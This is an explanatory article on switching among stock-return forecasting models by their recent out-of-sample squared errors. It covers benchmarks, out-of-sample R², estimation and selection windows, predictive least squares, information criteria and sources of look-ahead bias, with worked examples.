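# Choosing a return-forecasting model each period by its recent out-of-sample error

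## The selection rule and the terms it uses

A return forecast is an estimate of how much a stock, a portfolio or a whole market will gain or lose over the coming month or year. Economists have proposed dozens of forecasting models and do not agree on which is best. A forecaster can make a fixed choice, which means settling in advance on one model or one fixed average of models. Another common practice is to follow a switching rule, which means keeping a record of each model's past forecasts and, before every new forecast, choosing the model with the smallest average squared error on that record.

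The reason to switch between models is that nobody knows which model of returns is right, if any is, and a model that was right may stop being so. Pesaran and Timmermann (1995), in *Predictability of Stock Returns*, found that the power of economic variables to predict US stock returns changed over time. It was low in the calm markets of the 1960s and higher afterwards. Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive Return Predictability*, argues that when investors notice a method that works, they buy what it predicts will rise, which raises today's price and removes the predicted gain. Outside events can also change which variables predict returns. Oil prices, for example, helped to predict stock returns around the shocks of 1973 and 1974 but later lost that power. Timmermann's explanation is also a reason against switching to the model with the best record, because a long, good record attracts the investors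 whose trading may soon make the model fail.

### Returns, forecasts and squared errors

The excess return on an asset is its return minus the short-term risk-free interest rate. If the stock market returns 1.5% in a month when Treasury bills pay 0.3%, the excess return is 1.2%. For the whole stock market, economists call this the equity premium. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) reports that the US premium averaged 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%, so the premium is mostly noise.

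The workhorse model is the predictive regression, which relates next month's excess return to a variable whose value the forecaster has today:

$$r_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $x_t$ might be the dividend–price ratio (the past year's dividends divided by the current price), an interest rate or the inflation rate, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the return the regression doesn't explain. The forecaster estimates $a$ and $b$ from past data by least squares, which means choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between fitted and actual returns. Then she plugs in today's $x_t$. With $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.2$ and a dividend–price ratio of 4%, the forecast is 0.6%.

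A candidate model is one of the models the forecaster chooses among, and it includes both an equation and a way of estimating it. The same regression fitted to ten years of data and to a full century therefore counts as two candidates. Timmermann prefers the term forecasting "methods" for this reason. His nine initial methods ranged from a plain average of past returns to small neural networks.

If the forecast was 0.6% and the return was −2.4%, the error is −3 percentage points and the squared error is 9. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of these squares over many periods. Its square root (RMSE) is in percentage points and always ranks models in the same order as the MSE. Because squaring gives large misses more weight, one miss of ten points counts as much as twenty-five misses of two points, and a single crash can dominate the average over a short record.

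An MSE is a poor guide to forecast accuracy when it comes from the same data used to estimate the coefficients. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression can never raise the in-sample squared error, even if the variable is worthless, because the fit could always give it a coefficient of zero. In practice the fit gives a worthless variable a nonzero coefficient that matches noise in the sample, which makes the next forecast worse. Welch and Goyal ran a "kitchen sink" regression, with nearly all of their predictors included, on annual data from 1927 to 2005. In-sample it explained 13.81% of the variation in the equity premium, after adjusting for the number of variables. When they refitted the coefficients each year using only the data available by then, the regression's out-of-sample RMSE was 5.97 percentage points a year higher than that of forecasts equal to the past average.

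### The benchmark and the out-of-sample R²

The usual benchmark is the prevailing mean, which forecasts that next period's return will equal the average of the returns so far. At the end of December 1989, for example, the forecast for January 1990 is the average return up to December 1989. The prevailing mean requires estimating only one number and uses no predictor. It can also use a longer history than most of its rivals. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, computed it from returns going back to 1871 even when data for the competing predictor began decades later, arguing that the historical mean has this advantage in real life.

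The out-of-sample R² compares a forecast with the benchmark over a set of periods $s$:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_s (r_s - f_s)^2}{\sum_s (r_s - \bar r_s)^2}$$

where $f_s$ is the forecast for period $s$ and $\bar r_s$ is the prevailing mean, computed from returns up to $s-1$. It is positive when the forecast has the lower MSE and zero when the two tie, and there is no floor beneath it. The kitchen-sink regression, again with the adjustment for the number of variables, scored −139.03%.

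Good values are tiny. Campbell and Thompson show how tiny with an investor who weighs expected return against variance. Let $\gamma$ be her aversion to risk and $S$ the market's Sharpe ratio, its average excess return divided by the standard deviation. Without a forecast she earns on average $S^2/\gamma$ above the risk-free rate. With a forecast whose R² is $R^2$, she earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

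When $R^2$ and $S^2$ are both small, the investor's proportional gain is therefore roughly $R^2/S^2$. The monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 was 0.108, so $S^2$ is about 1.2%. Ten-year average earnings relative to price, one of the better predictors, reached a monthly out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.43% after Campbell and Thompson ruled out coefficients of the wrong sign and negative forecasts. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives about 0.36, so the investor's average excess return rises by about 36%, or about 1.7 percentage points a year if her risk aversion is three. Part of that increase compensates her for taking more risk. Still, an $R^2$ below 0.5% is worth having, and Campbell and Thompson warn that a large one would be "too profitable to believe".

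The same 0.43% looks much smaller as a difference in errors. If the prevailing mean has an RMSE of 5 percentage points a month, the better forecast has one of $5\sqrt{1-0.0043}$, or about 4.99. A forecaster who ranks models by their past errors is therefore looking for differences of about a hundredth of a point between errors of about five points.

Campbell and Thompson note that if returns are truly unpredictable, a regression will on average do worse than the prevailing mean, because it has an extra coefficient to estimate. A useless predictor should therefore have an out-of-sample R² slightly below zero on average. A predictor with a negative R² can still be useful for trading, because a forecast can be wrong about the size of returns and still carry information about their direction. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, bought or sold the market according to the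 level of a predictor, without turning that level into a numerical forecast. Their portfolios earned positive risk-adjusted returns on average, even though the predictors they used typically have negative out-of-sample R².

Not every study uses the prevailing mean as its benchmark, and the choice affects a model's measured performance. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) notes that the convention in finance is to use a forecast of zero for individual stocks and the historical mean for a market index. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains that the past average of a single stock can be very noisy. It often predicts worse than a forecast of zero, so measuring against it makes a model look better.

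For diversified portfolios the effect can be the opposite. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Their method had an average R² of 0.049 against zero and 0.041 against the mean. In the 1990 recession its R² was positive against zero (0.027) but negative against the mean (−0.019). This mean is the average over the evaluation sample itself, which no forecaster could have known in advance. No constant forecast has a smaller squared error on that sample, so R² against the mean can never exceed R² against zero. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses another benchmark, the average return over a moving window of recent months. Anyone comparing R² values from two papers should therefore first check which benchmark each paper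 uses.

### Estimation, selection and evaluation

A switching rule uses three spans of time that are easy to confuse. The estimation window is the past data the forecaster uses to fit a candidate model's coefficients. The selection window is the set of past periods over which she compares the candidates' out-of-sample errors to pick one. The evaluation period is the later span over which she or a reader judges the whole procedure, including the selection step.

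Timmermann's study supplies convenient dates. His monthly US returns run from December 1959 to December 2005, his first forecasts are for January 1970, and he tried selection windows of 18 to 120 months. With a selection window of 36 months the calendar looks like this:

- **December 1959 to December 1969.** The forecaster has data but no forecasts. She uses these years to fit the first set of coefficients.
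- **January 1970 to December 1972.** Every candidate produces a forecast each month. She acts on none of them and only records the errors.
- **January 1973 to December 2005.** Each month she picks a candidate and issues its forecast. These 396 months are the evaluation period.

Inside the evaluation period the other two windows move along with the date of the decision:

| Decision at the end of | Forecast for | Estimation window, expanding | Estimation window, rolling | Selection window |
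|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1972 | Jan 1973 | Dec 1959–Dec 1972 | Jan 1963–Dec 1972 | Jan 1970–Dec 1972 |
| Jan 1973 | Feb 1973 | Dec 1959–Jan 1973 | Feb 1963–Jan 1973 | Feb 1970–Jan 1973 |
| Nov 2005 | Dec 2005 | Dec 1959–Nov 2005 | Dec 1995–Nov 2005 | Dec 2002–Nov 2005 |

An expanding window keeps its starting date and grows by one month every month. A rolling window keeps its length, ten years in Timmermann's case, and drops the oldest month when it adds a new one. An expanding window gives steadier coefficients if the relation between predictor and return is stable, while a rolling window discards data from old conditions but gives noisier estimates. The choice affects even the prevailing mean, since averaging over all history treats the expected return as constant, while averaging over the last ten years allows it to drift. The selection record can also expand or roll, independently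 of the estimation window, so a forecaster can fit her models to forty years of data and choose among them on the last three.

The estimation and selection windows in the table overlap because the coefficients behind the forecast for January 1973 use data from 1970 to 1972. The errors in the selection window are still out-of-sample, since each comes from coefficients fitted only to data from before the month being forecast. The error for January 1970 belongs to a forecast fitted to data through December 1969, the error for February 1970 to one fitted through January 1970, and so on. The forecaster should not report the winner's MSE over 1970–72 as the accuracy of her procedure, because she picked that candidate for its low MSE.

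### The rule as a formula

Let $f_{j,s}$ be candidate $j$'s forecast of the return in period $s$, made at the end of period $s-1$. At time $t$, when the forecaster has just observed $r_t$, she computes each candidate's trailing MSE over the last $m$ periods,

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{j,t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=t-m+1}^{t} (r_s - f_{j,s})^2,$$

finds the candidate $j^*$ for which it is smallest, and issues $f_{j^*,t+1}$ as her forecast for the next period. A month later she adds the new error, drops the oldest and repeats the comparison. The formula assumes forecasts one period ahead. When a forecast covers a longer span, the sum has to stop earlier, at the last forecast whose outcome she has seen: at the end of June 2005 she cannot yet score a twelve-month forecast made in January.

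A made-up example with two candidates and a selection window of three months shows the mechanics (all figures in per cent):

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess return | 2.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Forecast, prevailing mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecast, regression | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

After month 3, the prevailing mean has a trailing MSE of 8.92 and the regression has one of 7.16, so the forecaster uses the regression for month 4. That month's forecast is the regression's worst, missing by 3.4 points. This one month reverses the ranking. Over months 2 to 4, the trailing MSE is 10.25 for the prevailing mean and 10.68 for the regression, so she returns to the prevailing mean for month 5. Selection windows are longer in practice, but the differences between candidate models are also much smaller.

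The criterion comes from statistics. Jorma Rissanen's *Order estimation by accumulated prediction errors* (1986) proposed choosing the number of parameters in a model by adding up its prediction errors. For regressions, this method is called predictive least squares. *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*, by Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki, writes it as a sum of squared forecast errors over the whole record, with each forecast fitted only to earlier observations. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, studied a version that starts the sum at a later point, which is close to using a trailing window.

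The idea of an investor who must choose a model again each period comes from finance. In the 1990s, Pesaran and Timmermann studied whether investors could have exploited the predictability of US returns at the time. In *A Recursive Modelling Approach to Predicting UK Stock Returns* (2000), they simulated the search for a forecasting model "in real time" on British data. Welch and Goyal combined this repeated search with Rissanen's criterion by selecting, each period, the combination of predictors with the lowest cumulative prediction error. The rolling form of Timmermann's "previous best" forecast is the rule above with $m = 120$ months.

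## Setting up the candidates, the windows and the criterion

To use a switching rule, a forecaster first has to list the candidate models, decide how to refit them, choose a selection window and decide how to handle awkward cases. She should do this before she sees how the rule performs, because each setting she adjusts afterwards gives her another chance to overfit past data.

### Which candidates to admit

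Every list of candidates should include the prevailing mean, which is the average of past returns. A switching rule has to pick one of its candidates, so if they all use predictors, the rule will use a predictor even when none works. When Welch and Goyal searched over combinations of predictors, they included the combination with no predictors, which is the prevailing mean. They point out that Pesaran and Timmermann's 1995 search did not consider it.

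Ten predictors yield 1,024 candidates if every combination is included, and fifteen yield 32,768. With so many, some useless model will probably have a good record by luck. Timmermann used only nine methods, of different kinds. Besides the prevailing mean, he used an autoregression, which predicts returns from earlier returns, and a version of it that adds factors extracted from 131 macroeconomic series. Two smoothing methods gave recent returns more weight, and the other four were nonlinear models. Variety matters more than number because switching can only help if the candidates do badly at different times, and three regressions on slightly different dividend ratios will mostly do badly together.

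### How to refit them

Every coefficient the forecaster estimates adds noise to her forecast. Rissanen and colleagues show that if a regression is correct and the unpredictable part of the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared forecast error is $\sigma^2(1+c)$, where $c$ is roughly $k/W$ for $k$ coefficients fitted to $W$ observations. Each coefficient therefore adds about $\sigma^2/W$ to the expected squared error.

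This sets a lower limit on the estimation window. Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013), in *Consistent Model Selection*, consider the extreme case of estimating the mean from the latest observation alone. A forecast of zero then has the lower MSE whenever the squared mean is smaller than the variance, even though the true mean isn't zero. With $W$ observations, the average has a lower MSE than zero only if $W$ exceeds the variance divided by the squared mean. For excess returns, that ratio is one over the squared Sharpe ratio. Campbell and Thompson's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 gives 86 months, so we need about seven years of data before we can expect the average excess return to forecast better than zero.

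By the same arithmetic, a predictor that truly explains 0.5% of monthly variation needs about 200 months of data. If the relation were stable, Timmermann's 120-month rolling windows would be too short for this predictor. A short window helps only when leaving out old data removes more error than the extra noise adds.

Refitting a regression every month takes little computation, so there is little reason not to do it. A large neural network may take too much computation to refit more than once a year. In that case, the forecasts on its record should come from the same yearly schedule, so that the record reflects the method she would use.

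### How far back to look and how often to choose

Timmermann describes a trade-off between short and long selection windows. A short window gives noisy estimates of how well a model forecasts, which raises the risk of finding predictability where there is none. A long window gives steadier estimates but can miss predictability that lasts only a few years. No general theoretical rule sets the window length, though some methods choose it from the data.

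Most studies reselect the model every period. With a 36-month window, two successive windows share 35 of their 36 errors, so the ranking changes mainly when two candidates are close or when a very large error enters or leaves. A candidate that missed a crash by more than the others did may return to first place exactly 36 months later, when that month drops out of the window, even though nothing suggests that its forecasts have improved.

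Reselecting once a quarter or once a year reduces the number of switches and therefore the trading costs of an investor who acts on the forecasts. It also slows the response when a model breaks down.

### Ties, extreme forecasts and short records

Exact ties are more common than one might expect. The number of past returns in Timmermann's autoregression is selected automatically, and for the US market it was often zero, which made the model almost the same as the prevailing mean. A tie matters only if the tied candidates issue different forecasts, in which case the forecaster needs a tie-break fixed in advance. Preferring the prevailing mean is sensible because it has the least estimation noise. Keeping the model already in use is also reasonable if switching costs money.

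Nonlinear models sometimes produce absurd forecasts. Timmermann uses an "insanity filter" that replaces a model's forecast with one of no change if the model predicts a change larger than any seen up to that date. Campbell and Thompson similarly rule out negative forecasts of the equity premium. The forecaster should apply any such filter before she records the error. If she filters only the winning model's next forecast, she will have chosen that model using errors from forecasts she would never have issued.

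A candidate with a short record is easy to misjudge, because the record may leave out a bad month. If the market falls 20% in a month when every model had forecast a return of about 0.5%, each model's squared error is about 420, which adds almost 12 to its MSE over a 36-month window. The usual MSE is about 25 if a typical error is five points. A model whose record starts just after the crash will therefore look far better than the rest, even if its forecasts are no better. The forecaster should compare candidates over the same months only, and admit a new one once it has a full window of errors. She also needs a plan for candidates that drop out. Timmermann's macroeconomic series stopped in December 2003, two years before his returns did, so one of his nine methods had no forecasts for the end of the sample.

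### A worked run of six months

The constructed example below has two candidate models. Model A always forecasts 0.5%, and model B changes its forecast each month. The trailing MSEs in each row cover the selection window, which is the previous three months. Returns and forecasts are in per cent.

| Month | Return | Forecast, A | Forecast, B | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | Trailing MSE, A | Trailing MSE, B | Choice | Squared error, rule |
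|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | | | | |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.25 | 1 | | | | |
| 4 | −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 20.25 | 25 | 3.58 | 1.00 | B | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 4 | 9.58 | 9.00 | B | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 8.92 | 10.00 | A | 2.25 |
| **Sum, months 4–6** | | | | **22.75** | **30** | | | | **31.25** |

The rule does worse than either model alone because it picks the worse of the two every month. B has the smaller error over the first three months, then misses the fall in month 4 by more than A does. B's recent error is still slightly smaller than A's, so the rule picks B for month 5, when it misses again. The rule then switches to A just before B's forecast becomes the better one.

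Small changes in the set-up alter the result. A selection window of one month would have reduced the sum to 27.50. Choosing once at the end of month 3 and keeping B would have given a sum of 30. If the return in month 4 had been 4 instead of −4, the rule would have stayed with B throughout, for a sum of 14 against 14.75 for A. The run illustrates a possible result but gives no estimate of how often it occurs.

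### Predictive least squares and its early errors

Rissanen's predictive least squares (PLS) is the switching rule's criterion with the selection window stretched over the whole record. After $n$ observations the forecaster picks the model whose one-step errors $e_t$ have the smallest sum of squares. PLS has no explicit penalty for extra coefficients, but it penalizes them all the same. Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, split the criterion into one part that measures fit and another that measures complexity. Rissanen and colleagues build on an exact version of this split:

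$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{n} e_t^2 \;=\; \mathrm{RSS}_n - \mathrm{RSS}_{t_0} + \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{n} d_t\, e_t^2$$

Here $t_0$ is the number of observations before the first forecast, and $\mathrm{RSS}_n$ is the sum of squared residuals from fitting the model once to all $n$ observations. The weight $d_t$ lies between zero and one and measures how much information observation $t$ adds about the coefficients, beyond what the earlier data provided. For a model with $k$ coefficients, the weights add up to about $k \ln n$, so the penalty increases with the number of coefficients.

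But most of this penalty comes from the beginning of the record. Estimating $k$ coefficients adds noise equal to about $k/t$ of the variance at observation $t$, which is large when $t$ is small. With 400 months of data and a first forecast after month 20, the first 69 of the 380 forecasts account for half of the total penalty.

These early errors keep favoring small models long after a larger model has begun to forecast better. Suppose model L has four more coefficients than model S, and that with perfectly known coefficients it would lower the error variance by 2%. Estimating the extra coefficients raises the error variance by a fraction $4/t$ in month $t$, so on average L forecasts better than S from about month 200. But by then L has accumulated much more error than S, and if the record began after month 20, L's total stays higher until about month 740. A forecaster who follows PLS would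 therefore use the worse model for about 45 years.

One correction is to use estimation windows of a fixed size. If every forecast comes from a fit to the same number of months, say 240, the extra noise in L's forecasts is about 4/240, or 1.7%, at every date. L's past forecasts are then as precise as its next one will be, and L leads on average from the start. The drawback is that the coefficients never become more precise as data accumulate. With a window of 120 months, the extra noise would be 3.3%, and S would always be the right choice.

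Wei proposed another remedy, a criterion based on Fisher information, which measures how much information the data contain about the coefficients. This criterion shares most of the large-sample properties of PLS and avoids some of its small-sample problems. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2015) weights the errors, so that a forecaster can start the record early without counting every error equally. The trailing window of the switching rule is a cruder remedy, since it drops old errors altogether.

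### Criteria that penalize parameters

A forecaster can also choose among models without making any past forecasts. She fits each model once to all the data and inflates its in-sample MSE, which understates the error to expect on new data. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, writes three common criteria in this form: adjusted R², the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, also called the Schwarz criterion or SIC). Each amounts to multiplying the MSE by a factor that depends on the number of coefficients $k$ and the number of observations $T$, then choosing the model with the smallest result.

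The table applies the factors to a forecaster who has 400 months of data and is deciding whether to add one predictor. The last two columns are approximate chances, assuming a stable relation and normally distributed noise.

| Criterion | Factor | Fall in MSE needed | Chance of adding a useless predictor | Chance of adding one that truly explains 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | $T/(T-k)$ | 0.25% | 32% | 67% |
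| AIC | $e^{2k/T}$ | 0.50% | 16% | 50% |
| BIC | $T^{k/T}$ | 1.5% | 1.4% | 15% |

The predictor in the last column is worth including because it lowers the error variance by 0.5%, while estimating its coefficient adds back only about 0.25%. BIC would still exclude it 85% of the time, but AIC would include about one useless predictor in six. Which mistake matters more depends on how many candidate predictors are useless, and for stock returns, most of them may well be useless.

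PLS and its variants fit on the same scale. Ing studied autoregressions and worked out the penalty per coefficient implied by starting the sum of errors after a fraction $\delta$ of the sample. In long samples it is approximately

$$1 + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{1-\delta}$$

where AIC has a penalty of 2 and BIC one of $\ln T$, which is 6.0 for 400 months. Starting the sum after month 20 gives 4.2, starting halfway gives 2.4, and counting only the last 40 months gives 2.05. So a switching rule with an expanding estimation window and a short selection window penalizes complexity about as much as AIC does. It is much less reliable than AIC, though, because it ranks the models on 40 noisy errors where AIC uses all 400 months.

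### Which criterion finds the best model

Statisticians judge selection criteria by two large-sample standards. A criterion is consistent if, when the true model is among the candidates, the chance of picking it approaches one as data accumulate. It is efficient if, when the truth is more complicated than any candidate, the forecasts it selects become as accurate as those of the best available approximation. BIC is consistent and AIC is efficient. Diebold considers consistency the less interesting property, since the true model is never among the candidates. That seems right for stock returns unless they are unpredictable. In that case the prevailing mean is the true model, or close to it, and a consistent criterion helps the forecaster avoid the other candidates.

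The results for out-of-sample errors appear to conflict. Wei proved that PLS is consistent under suitable conditions, but Kilian and Inoue (2003) found in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* that ranking models by simulated out-of-sample MSE can keep selecting models with too many parameters, however long the sample. They also found that information criteria identify the best approximating model in a stable setting.

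Inoue and colleagues trace the difference to how much data precedes the first forecast. Wei's result assumes a fixed number of initial observations, while Kilian and Inoue assume a fixed share of the sample. By Ing's formula, the penalty keeps growing with the sample, as BIC's does, if the forecasts always start at month 20. If they always start halfway through the sample, the penalty stays at 2.4 and some useless predictors will continue to get in.

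Inoue and colleagues also simulated the choice between a small model and one with an extra predictor. They fitted both models on rolling windows of various lengths and compared their errors over the rest of the sample. In one version, the predictor's coefficient drifted steadily from −0.5 to 0.5. The table shows how often each method picked the right model with 100 and with 1,000 observations.

| Method | Predictor useless | Coefficient constant at 0.25 | Coefficient drifting |
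|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 96%, 99% | 75%, 100% | 5%, 1% |
| Out-of-sample MSE, estimation window $\sqrt{T}$ | 99%, 100% | 22%, 99% | 19%, 100% |
| Out-of-sample MSE, estimation window half the sample | 81%, 82% | 74%, 100% | not reported |
| Out-of-sample MSE, estimation window 80% of the sample | 67%, 70% | 69%, 98% | not reported |

BIC does better than the out-of-sample methods overall when the coefficient is constant, but it fails almost completely when the coefficient drifts. The drifting coefficient averages zero over the whole sample, so a single fit to all the data finds no relation. A model refitted on short windows can follow the drift, and its errors show that the predictor helps.

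The simulation is good evidence that a record of past forecasts can reveal something that a full-sample fit hides, but weaker evidence that the switching rule will work for returns. The constant predictor in the simulation explains nearly 8% of the variation that the small model leaves unexplained, about fifteen times as much as a good monthly predictor of returns would. Even at that strength, the short-window method detected the drifting coefficient no more than one time in five with 100 observations.

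### Does holding data out waste information?

Diebold objects that out-of-sample comparison throws data away. If two regressions are identical except that one has extra predictors, and the noise is normally distributed, the most powerful test of whether those predictors matter is the ordinary F-test, which uses every observation. Bayesian model comparison also conditions on all the data. PLS leaves the first stretch of data out of the comparison and judges each model partly by forecasts from small samples. In return it is consistent, but so is BIC, which takes less work. Diebold adds that the forecaster has to pick the date at which the forecasts begin, and a careless or dishonest one can try several dates and keep the one that gives the result she prefers.

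Hansen and Timmermann (2015) show in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* that out-of-sample tests of equal accuracy between regressions are equivalent to tests of simple hypotheses about the coefficients. Conventional methods could test those hypotheses with greater power.

Welch and Goyal accept that an in-sample test is more powerful if the model is correct and stable, but they argue that nobody knows whether it is. They treat out-of-sample performance as a diagnostic, and any diagnostic loses some power when the model is sound. They also have evidence that low power was not the whole problem. If the predictors had failed out of sample only because their coefficients were hard to estimate, the errors should have been worst early on, when there was little data to fit. Most of the models did badly late in the sample, which suggests that the relations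 had changed or had never been real.

In the published version of the article, Diebold (2015) concedes that out-of-sample analysis remains useful for learning how models compared during particular historical episodes. But a forecaster who switches models is betting that the latest episode will continue. Kilian and Inoue show that when the underlying relation changes and the models do not allow for it, both information criteria and out-of-sample rankings can pick a model that is worse than another candidate. A forecaster can therefore use an out-of-sample record to detect that a model has broken down, but not to choose its replacement reliably.

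Regardless of power, squared out-of-sample forecast errors also have the practical advantage of putting all the candidates on one scale. AIC and BIC need a likelihood and a count of parameters, so they cannot rank a regression against a survey of analysts, and they are awkward to apply when one candidate uses ten years of data and another uses a century.

Timmermann uses both approaches. He uses BIC to choose the number of past returns in the autoregression, where the alternatives are similar regressions on the same data, and past errors to choose among the nine methods. He warns that it is unclear how well BIC works when the market keeps changing or the estimation window rolls.

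## Keeping future information out of the selection

Look-ahead bias is an apparent gain from using information that the forecaster did not have when she made the forecast. It is rarely deliberate and usually comes from an ordinary mistake, such as a spreadsheet row with the wrong date or a smoothing routine that averages values from before and after a date.

Small leaks of future information matter because even a good monthly predictor has an R² of only about 0.5%. An input that contains a trace of later data can reach an R² of 1% with a correlation of only 0.1 with the coming return. The switching rule makes the problem worse because, even if only one candidate in twenty has a leak, that candidate's record will look better than it should and the rule will tend to choose it.

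### The date on which an error becomes known

The error record lags when forecasts cover more than one period. At the end of December 2025, the newest 12-month forecast a forecaster can score is the one she made at the end of December 2024. The eleven she has made since then cover periods that have not ended.

Future information can easily enter the selection in a backtest (a simulation of the rule on historical data), because the file already contains every outcome. Suppose the researcher stores each error in the row for the month when she made the forecast. At the end of December 2025, code that averages the 36 rows before the current one would include eleven errors that nobody could have computed yet. The worst case is the November 2025 forecast, which still has eleven of its twelve months ahead. Future information can also enter when the researcher fits the candidate models. The regression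 pairs a predictor's value with the return over the following year, so the newest usable pair at the end of December 2025 has a predictor value from December 2024.

Welch and Goyal's five-year forecasts show how much the lag can matter. One of the better predictors at this horizon was the economy-wide ratio of investment to capital. The table gives the equity premium over each five-year span and the two forecasts of it, in per cent with continuous compounding.

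| Forecast made in | Years covered | Actual premium | Forecast, prevailing mean | Forecast, investment–capital ratio | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1996–2000 | 58 | 30 | 22 | Prevailing mean |
| 1996 | 1997–2001 | 27 | 31 | 9 | Prevailing mean |
| 1997 | 1998–2002 | −23 | 31 | −1 | Ratio |
| 1998 | 1999–2003 | −19 | 33 | −9 | Ratio |
| 1999 | 2000–2004 | −25 | 34 | −7 | Ratio |

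Suppose a careless backtest chooses a model at the end of 1999 by comparing errors on the rows for 1996 to 1998. The ratio has an MSE of 303 and the prevailing mean one of 1,879, so the rule picks the ratio just before the market falls. An investor in 1999 could not have known any of these errors. She could only have scored the 1995 forecast at the end of 2000 and the 1996 forecast at the end of 2001, and the prevailing mean did better both times. The first forecast in the table on which the ratio did better came due at the end of 2002, when most of the fall was over.

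The remedy is to store each error with the date of the forecast and the date of the last return the forecast covers, and to build the selection window from the second date. A quick check is to print the newest error used on one decision date and see whether its outcome was complete by then.

### Publication delays and revised data

Economic figures are normally dated by the period they measure but published later. The consumer price index for March appears in April, so a forecast made at the end of March can use figures only through February. Welch and Goyal therefore wait one month before using inflation in their monthly regressions. They wait longer for company accounts. From March to December, their book-to-market ratio uses book values from the end of the previous year, but in January and February it uses those from the year before that, presumably because the new accounts are not out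 yet.

Interpolated data can still let future information into the selection. If a straight line joins the December and March figures, the values for January and February depend partly on the March figure. Welch and Goyal estimated the stock index's earnings from 1988 on by interpolating quarterly figures. Anyone who uses such a series for monthly forecasts should check how it was interpolated.

Revisions are harder to deal with because they change numbers that were public at the time. A statistical agency publishes a first estimate of industrial production and then corrects it, sometimes for years. A file downloaded today holds the corrected figures, while an investor in 1995 had only the first ones. Pesaran and Timmermann used 12-month averages of the macroeconomic series in their 1995 study to reduce this effect. Averaging helps when revisions cancel out over a year, but a revision that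 raises the whole year's level also raises the average.

Döpke, Hartmann and Pierdzioch (2006), in *Real-time macroeconomic data and ex ante predictability of stock returns*, measured how much a forecaster would gain from having the revised macroeconomic figures. They used a Bundesbank archive that preserves the figures as they stood in each month from 1994 to 2005. A simulated investor forecast monthly German excess returns by searching a large set of macroeconomic and financial variables for the best model, once with the macroeconomic figures available at each date and once with the revised ones. The macroeconomic series were industrial production, new orders and the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and an estimate of what the economy can sustain.

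The revisions were substantial, but both versions of the data predicted returns about equally well, and the investor's risk-adjusted performance was similar. The set of macroeconomic series the investor considered could matter a good deal more.

This is only partly reassuring for a forecaster with no archive of first releases, because macroeconomic data added little to the forecasts in either version. Döpke and colleagues suggest that most of the predictive power came from other variables, such as the oil price and the dividend yield, in which case revisions would have had little effect. Using revised data is riskier for a candidate model that relies on the output gap alone, because estimating the gap requires a trend, and later data change that trend.

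The most reliable check is to rerun the selection on data archived at each forecast date. Without an archive, a forecaster can at least drop the heavily revised series and see whether the switching rule keeps its advantage. Market prices, dividends and interest rates are much safer to use because they generally aren't re-estimated later.

### Predictors built with full-sample coefficients

Some predictors are themselves the output of a regression, and the date of that regression matters as much as the date of the data. The best-known case is the consumption–wealth ratio of the economists Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson, which they call *cay*. The idea is that households consume more, relative to their wealth and income, when they expect high returns. Lettau and Ludvigson regress the logarithm of consumption, $c_t$, on the logarithms of wealth, $a_t$, and income, $y_t$, and take the gap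 between actual consumption and the part that wealth and income explain:

$$cay_t = c_t - \hat\beta_a a_t - \hat\beta_y y_t$$

The variables on the right-hand side with a subscript $t$ are measured in period $t$, but the two coefficients are estimated from the whole sample. The value of *cay* for 1970 therefore depends on consumption, wealth and income over the following decades.

Lettau and Ludvigson tested the predictor out of sample by refitting the regression of returns on *cay* each period with past data only, but they kept the coefficients inside *cay* itself that were estimated from the full sample. Welch and Goyal repeated the test with a second version, in which they re-estimated those coefficients each period too. Their R² values below are adjusted for the number of variables.

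| | Coefficients from the full sample | Coefficients from past data only |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample R², annual forecasts | 16.78% | −4.33% |
| The same, 1976–2005 only | 7.60% | −12.39% |
| Reduction in annual RMSE against the prevailing mean | 1.61 points | −0.14 points |
| Out-of-sample R², five-year forecasts | 30.35% | 9.10% |

When its coefficients are estimated using data from after the forecast date, *cay* forecasts far better than any other single predictor that Welch and Goyal tried on annual data. It forecasts worse than the prevailing mean when the coefficients use only data available at the time. A switching rule that included the version estimated with later data would probably have chosen it for much of the sample, and the rule's forecasts would have seemed very accurate.

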